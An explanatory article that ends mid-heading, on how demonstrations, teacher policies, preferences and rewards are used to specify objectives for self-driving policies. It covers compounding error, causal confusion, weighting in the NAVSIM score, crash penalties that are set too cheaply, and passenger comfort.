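# Combining demonstrations, preferences and rewards to specify objectives for driving policies

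## Driving policies and what they learn from human driving

A driving policy is a learned program that turns what a car senses into a plan for where the car goes next. Most self-driving systems have divided this job between detection software, which finds vehicles and lane lines, and separately built, hand-written rules that act on the detections. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) proposes replacing this arrangement with a single network that learns from recordings of people driving. The idea dates back to ALVINN, a steering network of the late 1980s, and NVIDIA returned to it with PilotNet in 2016. It is appealing because nobody has written down a complete formula for good driving, but there are enormous numbers of recordings of people driving reasonably well. These recordings are the oldest of several imperfect signals that developers now use to convey what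 they want from a policy.

Nearly all driving policies receive camera images, most also receive the car's speed and some indication of the route, and some add LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances). For example, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the autonomous-driving research group KE:SAI, gives a complete open training recipe for a network with 68 million adjustable parameters. The network receives the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters and produces written reasoning alongside its plan.

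A driving policy usually outputs a trajectory, a sequence of future positions covering a few seconds, which a separate controller converts into steering and pedal movements. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each point of the trajectory by its position and heading. Its network assigns a probability to every trajectory in a fixed set, built by clustering human drives, and the car follows the most probable one. Some policies output control commands instead of a trajectory. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) trains a small network that sets throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second in the driving simulator CARLA.

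### Learning by imitation

A demonstration is a recorded example of driving, and imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations. In its plainest form, behaviour cloning, this is ordinary curve fitting. Take N recorded moments. Each moment i has an observation oᵢ, which is what the car sensed, and a target yᵢ, which is the trajectory that the human went on to drive. In their survey of the field, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the quantity to minimise as an average:

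(1/N) × Σᵢ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

Here π(oᵢ) is the trajectory that the policy plans, and L is the imitation loss for one example, which measures how far the plan is from the recorded trajectory. When the trajectory is a series of points, L is typically a distance, such as the squared gap between planned and recorded positions at each time step. Policies that use a language model often represent the trajectory as a sequence of discrete tokens, and L is then higher when the model assigns lower probability to the recorded token.

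A recorded drive captures customs such as how much room to leave behind a lorry, how long to hesitate before merging, and when a wave from another driver settles who goes first. Rules for scoring a drive can detect a collision or a jerky stop, but Yang and colleagues point out in the survey that fixed rules often miss whether a yield is well timed or a lane change natural. A policy that copies human driving learns such customs without anyone having to define them, at least where the recordings contain enough examples.

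Recordings of human driving mix these customs with everything else drivers do, though. According to *CausalDrive* (2026), each recorded trajectory combines an intention, roughly where the car is heading, with a style, which is how it follows, yields or overtakes on the way. The policy has to infer both from one target, which makes poor use of the data. A related problem arises at forks in the road. If half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, a squared-distance loss is smallest for the average of the two paths, which KE:SAI notes runs between the lanes. Its policy therefore generates trajectories with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. Such a model can in principle learn both branches and commit to one.

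Recorded driving also covers some situations poorly. Kieto worked to balance left turns, right turns and straight driving across 448 recordings, but 89% of the training examples still went straight and only 2% had the brake on, because a 30-second clip of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. The loss is an average over examples, so a policy can be bad at braking with little effect on its loss. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, measured the effect of this kind of imbalance on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in which about 75% of the scenes go straight. Their baseline policy missed the human path by an average of 0.75 metres when going straight and 1.07 metres when turning. More hours of the same driving improve performance on rare events only slowly, and no number of hours makes a pure imitator reliably better than the people it copies. Wang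 (2026), in *DriveZero*, gives this dependence on the quality and coverage of the recordings as the reason for training a planner without human trajectories.

### Open loop, closed loop and compounding error

The training just described is open loop. The policy proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene, the loss compares it with the recording, and the next scene comes from the recording regardless of the proposal. On the road, the policy runs in closed loop, meaning that its actions determine what it sees next. A simulator can reproduce this. In AlpaSim, described in KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), every action changes the state of the simulated car, and the simulator then renders camera images from the new position for the policy's next decision.

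Small errors compound when a policy learns from recordings of human driving. Suppose the policy steers slightly too far right and the car ends up thirty centimetres off the lane centre. Human drivers are seldom there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The policy's next output is less accurate, the car drifts further, and the recordings contain even fewer examples from its new position. Eventually the car leaves the lane, although no single decision was far from what a human would have done.

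*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the classic worst-case analysis of how an imitation policy's errors compound. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs on a state the expert would have visited, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive. At each step the chance of a first error is at most ε, and in the worst case all later steps, of which there are at most T, also go wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T²ε, compared with Tε if errors were isolated. At Kieto's twenty decisions a second, a minute of driving is 1,200 decisions. With an error probability of 1 in 10,000, isolated errors would average 0.12 a minute, while the worst-case bound is 144.

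The theoretical results are even worse for continuous actions such as steering and acceleration. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in execution can exceed the error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even where disturbances die out on their own and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. The proof constructs two possible environments, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't contain enough information for an imitator to determine which environment it is in, and any imitator that fits them well must destabilise one of the two.

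The proof covers only imitators that are themselves smooth and simple, so other kinds may avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion models, and policies that commit to several actions at a time, did much better on their hard test case. Many driving policies plan several seconds ahead, which resembles committing to several actions. But a car that replans ten times a second carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan, so it is unclear how much it would benefit. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help, even with plain cloning.

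In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo found that plain cloning could not handle complex scenes even with 30 million examples, so they added synthetic examples in which they perturbed the expert's driving. Ross and colleagues had earlier proposed a more direct remedy, DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches.

Kieto's cloned policy, by contrast, drove for hours in CARLA without a collision, including on routes outside its training data, so the worst case is not typical. But there was no other traffic, and the policy received lane-centre points computed from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, which make staying in lane much easier. Each training clip also began with the car up to 25 centimetres to one side of the lane centre and up to three degrees off its heading. Kieto introduced these offsets for variety, and they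 may have supplied some of the spread that the theory requires.

### The copycat problem

Compounding error starts with small mistakes by a policy that is roughly right, but a policy can also reach a low loss by learning the wrong rule. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car that waits at a red light and pulls away on green. If the driver's only choices are brake and throttle, the recording is a run of brake actions followed by a run of throttle actions. A policy that repeats the previous action gets every step right except the one where the light changes, so it earns an excellent score on the recording but never pulls away when it controls the car.

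This is the copycat problem. Wen and colleagues argue that it arises when two conditions are both met: the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next, and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs. Driving almost always meets the first condition, and a speed reading or two consecutive images are enough to meet the second. The hypothesis explains why, in experiments by several research groups, policies that saw a history of images predicted held-out human actions better than policies that saw one image, but drove worse.

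Researchers treat the copycat problem as a special case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a standard example. If the camera can see the dashboard, the brake indicator light predicts braking in the next moments very well, so an imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is already on and ignore the hazard in the road that caused both the light and the braking.

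The problem persists. KE:SAI (November 2026) identifies two inputs that invite shortcuts, the car's own speed and the target points. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the car's current speed predicts its future speed well, but a policy that learns to rely on this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A policy can also learn to steer towards the target points even when one lies off the road.

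KE:SAI's recipe at first withholds both the car's speed and the target points. In the first stage, the network learns only to interpret its camera images. In the second, a planner with access to the car's speed is added and learns to drive without target points. The third stage introduces target points, but the training procedure removes each one 91% of the time, which leaves three quarters of the examples with none. With the same computing budget, this order worked better than giving the planner target points from the start. The recipe also gives the policy an image from one second earlier, because a single image carries no information about motion and would leave the car's speed as the only clue. Under Wen and colleagues' second condition, a past image can also lead the policy to the shortcut, so adding it reduces one risk but introduces another. The team had about 1,800 hours of driving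 data and still arranged its whole training schedule around such shortcuts, which suggests that data alone does not remove them.

Existing policies can rely heavily on their own motion. When Tang and colleagues set the speed input of their baseline to zero, its average distance from the human path rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. Some of that reliance is legitimate, because any planner needs to know how fast it is going, and the distance for their corrected policy also rose, from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. A scene in which another car cuts in is stronger evidence of excessive reliance, though it is only one scene. The baseline's attention, the weighting it gives to different inputs, fell mostly on its own past path, and it failed to slow in time.

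In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies respond to what is in front of them. They took photographs with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian, and compared the plans that six released policies produced with and without the person. Since the recorded car was mostly stationary, they also fed the policies speeds of 4 and 8 metres a second. In 787 combinations of policy, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where that person went. The policies avoided the pedestrian in 15 of these cases (1.9%), meaning that the plan made with the pedestrian present moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Making the photograph look like night moved the plans further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did.

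These were edited images in an open-loop test, and a policy that replans many times a second might react a moment later. At least two of the six policies had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation alone cannot explain the results. In the pedestrian test, however, erasing the person changed the policies' average distance from the human path by at most 0.07 metres, so an imitation loss based on that distance could hardly have taught them to take the person into account.

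### What distance leaves out

In emergency braking, squared error can penalise a safe plan as heavily as one that causes a collision. Suppose the car ahead stops suddenly and the human driver stops a metre and a half behind it. A plan that stops two metres further on than the human hits the car ahead, while a plan that stops two metres short of the human's position leaves a slightly generous gap. Squared error gives both plans a penalty of four. Shang and colleagues use a braking case of this kind to argue that a symmetric loss cannot represent danger that depends on the direction of the error. They also describe an overtaking case in which a plan stays very close to the human path but still leaves its lane and collides.

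Distance from the human trajectory can rank plans in the wrong order. KE:SAI gives the example of a recorded car travelling at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at a safe 70 km/h falls about eight metres further behind the recording every second, and its average displacement error is 18.75 metres. A plan that keeps its speed and swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of 0.90 metres. Distance can also miss differences in comfort, because two plans can be equally far from the human path when one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

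A policy that copied the human driver exactly would be as safe as the human. But some error always remains, and the imitation loss penalises it equally in the harmless direction and the dangerous one. A developer could penalise overshooting more than stopping short, but which direction is dangerous depends on where other cars are and what they do next. A loss that accounts for this has to evaluate outcomes, and the recording alone does not contain the outcomes of plans that nobody drove.

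### Post-training

Post-training is any further training of a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. The survey by Yang and colleagues uses the term only for refinement with supervision that goes beyond the original recordings. KE:SAI uses it more loosely, for the stage that adds target points, where the policy still copies human drives.

Developers supplement the copying of human driving with three main signals. A teacher is a stronger policy, often with access to information the deployed car lacks, whose outputs the driving policy is trained to match. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two trajectories for the same scene is better. A reward is a number assigned to an action or a trajectory, and reinforcement learning tries to maximise it. According to the survey, developers use such different signals because they cannot in general reduce safety, comfort and the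 other qualities of good driving to one fully specified objective.

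## Why safety, comfort and progress do not fit one score

A reward or benchmark score has to reduce a drive to one number. A policy trained to maximise that number will trade one quality of driving for another whenever doing so raises the score, so the weight given to each quality matters as much as the choice of qualities. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines why these weights are so hard to set correctly.

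Driving has many attributes, measured in different units. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. People also disagree about which matter most. A late passenger wants speed, a cyclist wants space, and a taxi company wants to save fuel. The right balance can vary between regions, and between trips in the same car. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a proposed score serves all these people, so even a designer with the right formula would struggle to show that it was right.

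Crashes are also much rarer than discomfort. Suppose a reward subtracts 0.01 each time a car brakes hard and 100 for a crash, which makes a crash 10,000 times worse. A car that brakes hard ten times an hour loses 1,000 points for braking over 10,000 hours, as much as it would lose for ten crashes. A policy could therefore raise its total by eliminating hard braking, even if this caused nine extra crashes.

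### Three attributes and a common currency

Knox and colleagues tried to define three of the attributes themselves. The fraction of the route covered, an obvious measure of progress, gives the same average score of 0.5 to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Counting only completed trips would fix this case, but it would give no credit for a drop-off one street from the destination. The value of arriving also depends on information the car doesn't have, such as whether a passenger going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or wants a snack.

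Lawfulness is even harder to score. A designer could add up the penalties for each offence, but these include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. The penalties also leave out the harm an offence does to other people. If the designer adds that harm, some of it may already be counted under collisions. The designer would also need to encode traffic law and its penalties for every region where the car drives.

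Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like, so that the passenger briefly wonders whether the driver has seen the hazard. Nothing dangerous happens, and a record of collisions would not show the passenger's fright. Ratings after each ride might show it, but people report their own experience unreliably and may not want a survey after every trip. Whether passengers book again could be better evidence, although that also depends on things like price and waiting time.

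Adding together good measures of safety, comfort and progress might not produce a good overall score. If success means reaching the destination without a collision, both conditions must hold, but in a sum, a high score on one can offset a low score on the other.

Knox and colleagues suggest handling the different units by converting every outcome to money. The score would be the expected change in net profit across everyone the drive affects, with non-financial outcomes priced at what people are willing to pay. Some of these prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation prices small changes in the risk of death using a value of statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. A smoother manoeuvre that raised the risk of a death by one in a hundred million would have to be worth at least 12 cents to the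 people in the car.

Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy on a score measured in money. Such a score would settle the question of units but not the disagreement between people. Adding up gains and losses allows a passenger's saved minutes to offset a pedestrian's extra risk, and people with more money are willing to pay more for the same thing. The advantage of money is that the prices are visible, so a regulator can dispute a price of 12 cents much more easily than a weight of 2 in a formula.

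### The price of comfort in PDMS

Any weighted score sets prices, whether or not its designers think of them that way. A good example is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, of the benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024). NAVSIM gives a policy the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and asks for a plan covering the next four seconds. It then simulates a car following that plan while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording. The score for each scene is

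PDMS = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the whole car stays on lanes, junctions or parking areas, and 0 if any corner leaves them.
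- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely cover. It ranges from 0 to 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car would always have more than 0.9 seconds before hitting something at its current speed and heading, and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and a few related quantities all stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

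If either of the multiplied terms is zero, the whole score is zero, however high the other terms are. *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that the averaged terms allow compromises between qualities such as comfort and progress.

Two plans that avoid collisions, stay on the road and keep TTC at 1 can get the same score even if one is harsh but quick and the other is smooth but slow. The harsh plan, with EP at 0.9 and C at 0, scores (4.5 + 5 + 0)/12, or 0.79. The smooth plan, with EP at 0.5 and C at 1, scores (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12, which is also 0.79. The weights treat a smooth ride as equal to 40% of the progress that was safely available. A passenger with a broken rib would want comfort to count for more than that, and a passenger about to miss a flight would want it to count for less.

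NAVSIM took its weights from an earlier rule-based planner and a 2023 planning competition. It reports that they are robust because the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge stayed in the same order when all the weights were equal. But equal weights would have separated the two plans above, scoring the harsh one 0.63 and the smooth one 0.83, so the top three entries evidently did not differ in ways that made the weights matter. Their unchanged order is less reassuring when the score is a training target, because a policy in training can search for any trade-offs that raise its score under the chosen weights. Yang and colleagues report that developers do use PDMS directly as a reward.

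Because the comfort and TTC terms are pass-or-fail, making a plan harsher does not lower its comfort score further once it has exceeded a limit. Similarly, a plan that leaves 0.91 seconds to a collision gets the same TTC score as one that leaves five seconds.

NAVSIM's newer score, EPDMS, gives comfort more weight relative to progress. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), it adds vetoes for driving direction and traffic lights, gives lane keeping a weight of 2, and replaces the one comfort term with two, each also weighted 2. Progress keeps its weight of 5, so failing both comfort terms lowers the score as much as losing 80% of the available progress, whereas failing the older score's single comfort term was equivalent to losing 40%. EPDMS also drops a penalty when the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This uses the demonstration to make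 some allowance for context, such as a parked lorry that forces everyone over the line.

### What early rewards implied about crashes

Knox and colleagues also reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, most of them published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers for information missing from the papers. For nine of the ten rewards, they could compare the return, meaning total reward, of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly anyone would want the crashing car to earn less, but under seven of the nine rewards it did not.

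For example, the reward in the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted two points if the car was fully outside its lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route would score 501 points, while a parked car would score none.

Passing this test does not make a reward safe, because a crash can rank below parking and still be too cheap. To find out how cheap, Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points. Let G be the return of an outcome and p the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

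G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At this value of p, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half a route. The distance driven per crash is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Suppose a successful trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, a crash earns −900 and the route is 10 km long. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when p, the chance of completing a trip, is 900/1,000, or 0.9. At that point the car completes nine trips for every crash. If the crashed trip counts as half a route, the car covers 9.5 route lengths, or 95 km, per crash. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 100 km therefore scores higher than one that stays parked, even though the crash penalty is nine times the value of a trip.

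The two rewards that had passed the first test did far worse than that. One, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and a small penalty for each moment spent waiting. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for success, −1 for never moving and −10.1 for a crash. That makes p about 0.83, or five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this means a crash every 110 metres. The other reward, for driving through crowds, had a crash penalty that grew with the square of the speed, and its indifference point was a crash every 1.02 km.

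Knox and colleagues compared these figures with real crash rates. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old's. Even the strictest would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the teenager. This implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. To require the same level of safety, the example above would need a crash penalty of about −20,000 instead of −900.

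The estimates are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing game, where crashes injure no one. But only enormous errors in the assumptions could close a 2,000-fold gap.

### Why designers make crashes cheap

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties mild. A policy crashes constantly at the start of training. If it crashes on half its trips under the reward in the example, its average return is −400, and it can raise this to 0 by not moving. It then gathers no more driving experience and never improves.

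Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think that developers can avoid it, either by beginning with a policy that already drives well or by starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Keeping the penalty small permanently works less well, because the penalty size that stops a car from moving depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty that suits an untrained policy will be too small once the policy improves. Starting from a competent policy suits post-training particularly well, since the policy has already learned from demonstrations before reward training begins.

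Later experiments confirm that policies learn to stay still, though they test a more extreme reward. *DriveMind* (2025) trained comparison policies with −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and they ended up barely moving. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports the same for one of its comparison policies. Parking is optimal under such a reward because it earns 0, the same as a perfect drive, so the policy has no reason to prefer driving. These results show that a reward must include progress, but they provide little evidence about how heavily it can penalize collisions once it does.

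Both studies also tested a richer hand-written reward called Chen-SAC, which combines speed, collisions, lane position and smoothness. In *DriveMind*, its large safety penalties dominated and the driving was often too cautious. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the policy trained with it was the fastest of those compared, averaging 25 km/h, and had 2.71 collisions per kilometre. The implementations may differ, but the contrast suggests that the effect of a set of weights depends on the training and the roads it is used with.

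Designers also add rewards to speed up learning. Most of a trip's value comes at the end, when the passenger arrives, and a policy that crashes within seconds never receives it. So designers reward behaviour that usually helps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. Some rewarded the car for staying near the lane centre or overtaking, and others penalised changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Each of these is a rule of thumb that can be wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

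Some forms of shaping are safe because they leave the best policy unchanged. The best known adds reward only for changes in a score assigned to the policy's situation, so a car that drives in a circle back to where it started gains nothing overall. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed such a guarantee. One team did notice that its racing car took poor lines through bends because the shaping rewarded it for staying in the middle of the track.

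Shaping, crash-versus-parked comparisons and indifference points are three of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward. Three more are to look for loopholes, such as a car circling to collect the same progress reward repeatedly, for missing attributes, and for attributes that count twice. For example, a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both penalize the same dented bumper. The last two checks are whether the designers described the training problem completely, which only one of the ten papers did, and whether they tuned the reward by watching what the policy learned and adjusting the weights until it looked right. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their process had tuned their rewards this way. The resulting weights may suit only one learning algorithm on one set of roads, which could be what happened to Chen-SAC.

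### Whether later rewards do better

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found many of the same faults. Most of the rewards they reviewed summed their terms, several left out comfort entirely, and none adapted to the driving context. They found no framework for checking a reward apart from Knox and colleagues' manual tests. But their sample includes some of the same papers, so their findings are only partly evidence about newer work.

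Rewards from 2025 and 2026 have improved in some respects. Several account for the severity of a crash. *CRAFT* (2026), for example, gives a larger penalty for a faster first impact. It also makes some allowance for context by penalising a slow car only when the road ahead is clear. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses different rewards for a fast ride, a comfortable ride and an emergency stop, according to the passenger's request, so it does not impose one balance on everybody.

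Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, goes further and draws most of the weights at random for each simulated driver. A driver earns 0.25 points for each waypoint. With a middling collision weight of 0.5, a driver who hits another car at 10 metres a second loses 1 point, equal to the reward for four waypoints. The crash also ends the drive and any chance of further reward. Sisask deliberately lets some drivers have a collision weight close to zero, to fill the simulation with many kinds of driver.

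The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) passes the test that seven of the nine early rewards failed. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches, giving −5 to any stretch with a collision and about 0 to one in which the car makes no progress. Poor comfort can at most halve the reward for progress. The −5 penalty is probably still too small. At 50 km/h, a car that crashed once every 2,000 km, like the drunk teenager, would complete about 45,000 stretches per crash. The indifference point would be that high only if a good stretch earned no more than about 0.0001, and it almost certainly earns far more.

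Where the numbers allow a direct calculation, the penalties for crashing are still low. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The heavier penalty for hitting vulnerable people is an improvement on a flat one. But if only these terms count and a parked car earns 0, a car that crashes about once per route length scores the same as a parked one. PDMS is not much stricter. A car that starts a scene stationary and never moves scores 7/12 when progress was possible, because it loses only the progress term. A car that drives perfectly in seven scenes out of twelve and crashes in the other five gets the same average score.

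| Reward or score | Crash | Parked | Success | Successes per crash at which driving only equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | −900 | 0 | 100 | 9 |
| Original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none, since a crash beats parking |
| Junction crossing | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, hitting a vehicle | −10 | 0 | 25 | 0.4 |
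| PDMS, per four-second scene | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.4 |

Nobody decides whether to put a car on the road by comparing its PDMS with that of a parked car. A developer can also restrain a policy outside its reward, for example by making safety a constraint or ranking rules in strict order. A low crash penalty does less harm when the policy can find a way to drive that avoids crashes altogether, because it then faces no trade-off. The size of the penalty matters when driving slightly faster or leaving a slightly smaller gap adds a little risk, which is common in traffic.

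### What passengers find comfortable

Comfort is hard to put into a formula, even when crashes are set aside. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the usual proxies, including penalties for jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and for jittery steering or throttle. These are easy to compute, but it is less clear that they match how comfortable people feel.

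de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, tested this with 23 people in a car body on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed while the platform gave them 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s². They gave each push a number for discomfort and later matched their numbers to seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible".

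Discomfort rose steadily with acceleration. Forward pushes up to 1.23 m/s² were "so-so" or better. "Terrible" began at 2.12 m/s², an extrapolation slightly beyond the strongest push anyone experienced. The limits for sideways pushes were about 0.25 m/s² lower.

Higher jerk unexpectedly reduced discomfort on average, but the effect was small. More jerk meant less discomfort for 12 participants and more for six. In the model fitted to everyone's ratings, raising jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³ lowered discomfort by 0.7 points on the seven-point scale, while raising acceleration from 0.4 to 2 m/s² increased it by 3.7. This is probably because pushes with higher jerk were also shorter. Some participants said these were over too quickly to bother them, though others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment did not include abrupt emergency-style braking, so it does not show that jerk is harmless. But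 a reward that penalises jerk without accounting for how long a push lasts could make a ride less comfortable.

Researchers also disagree about how much acceleration is comfortable. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* cites limits of 2 m/s² for comfortable acceleration and 1 m/s³ for jerk. *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State* describes a collision-avoidance system that treats braking at up to 4 m/s² as comfortable. From 50 km/h, a car needs 78 metres to stop at de Winkel and colleagues' "so-so" limit, 48 metres at 2 m/s² and 24 metres at 4 m/s². A lower comfort limit therefore requires the car to detect hazards earlier. The robotaxi company Motional observes that when another vehicle stops short, the safest response may be to brake fast and hard. In that case, a penalty for hard braking counts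 against the right decision.

How a score combines jerk across vehicles also matters. *Comparative Study of Cooperative Platoon Merging Control Based on Reinforcement Learning* trains policies for groups of merging vehicles with two alternative rewards, one based on the average jerk across vehicles and the other on the highest. Suppose one vehicle out of ten has a jerk of 10 m/s³ and the rest have none. This group scores better on average jerk than a group in which every vehicle has a jerk of 2, because its average is only 1, but it scores much worse on highest jerk. Under the average, the comfort of the other passengers can offset one person's bad ride, which is not possible under the highest value.

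Most of these measures cannot detect motion sickness. It comes from slow, repeated motion with cycles of roughly two to ten seconds, such as the surging of stop-and-go traffic, and it builds up over minutes. NAVSIM's four-second scenes contain two cycles at most. A policy could pass every comfort check and still make its passengers ill. Motion sickness could matter more in automated cars than in ordinary ones, because people who used to drive become passengers. Diels (2022) warns that even slight discomfort could spoil the main benefit of not having to drive, which is being able to do something else.

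How a ride feels also depends on whether passengers can tell what is coming. Participants in De Winkel and colleagues' study said the unpredictability of the pushes was itself uncomfortable, and a view of the road might have helped. Limits on acceleration do not capture this discomfort or the fright of late braking.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would like one possible way around these difficulties, which is to have the car copy its owner's driving. Fifteen students drove a simulator, and in a later session they rode as passengers in cars with four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one was theirs. On average, they preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. Yet on each task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they believed was most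 like theirs, and about half were wrong about which one that was. The style people preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the one they took for their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

The study was small, and its simulator did not move, which probably made aggressive driving feel milder than it would on the road. But in a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, reported in Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021), most also wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. If this is right, a car trained on its owner's demonstrations would learn a style that the owner doesn't want as a passenger, and asking people to compare rides would be more informative.

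Preferences in Basu and colleagues' study also changed with the situation. Participants wanted the car to drive clearly more cautiously than they had when changing lanes in front of a fast-approaching car and when turning left after stopping at a light. When a slow car ahead forced them to change lanes and merge back, several had left more room than even the defensive car did. One participant complained that the car left too much room when it was replaying that participant's own driving. A single weight for comfort or caution could therefore be right for a passenger in one manoeuvre but wrong in another.

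## Teacher policies that label what the learner does

A policy that copies a teacher has a target to match at every moment, as it does when copying human recordings, so it does not need a score of its own. Unlike the recordings, a teacher policy can also supply targets for situations that no human driver got into, including those the learner's own mistakes create.

The standard way to do this is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

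1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner drives. The expert does not control the car, but gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reaches.
3. The learner retrains on all the labelled states collected so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

If the learner drifts thirty centimetres to the right, the next round of training includes that position, with the expert's steering back towards the lane centre as the label. This can reduce the worst-case compounding error. A cloned policy can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert over T decisions. For DAgger the limit is uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T. ε is the error rate on the states that learners reached, and u is the most mistakes that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With 1,200 decisions, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a u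 of 5, the part that grows with the length of the drive falls from 144 to 0.6. But if the expert cannot recover from a mistake either, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human expert supplying the steering. A policy that copied only the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In a second test on Super Mario Bros., a policy that copied only the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings, unlike DAgger's, never included standing right next to one.

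### Why the teacher is usually a program

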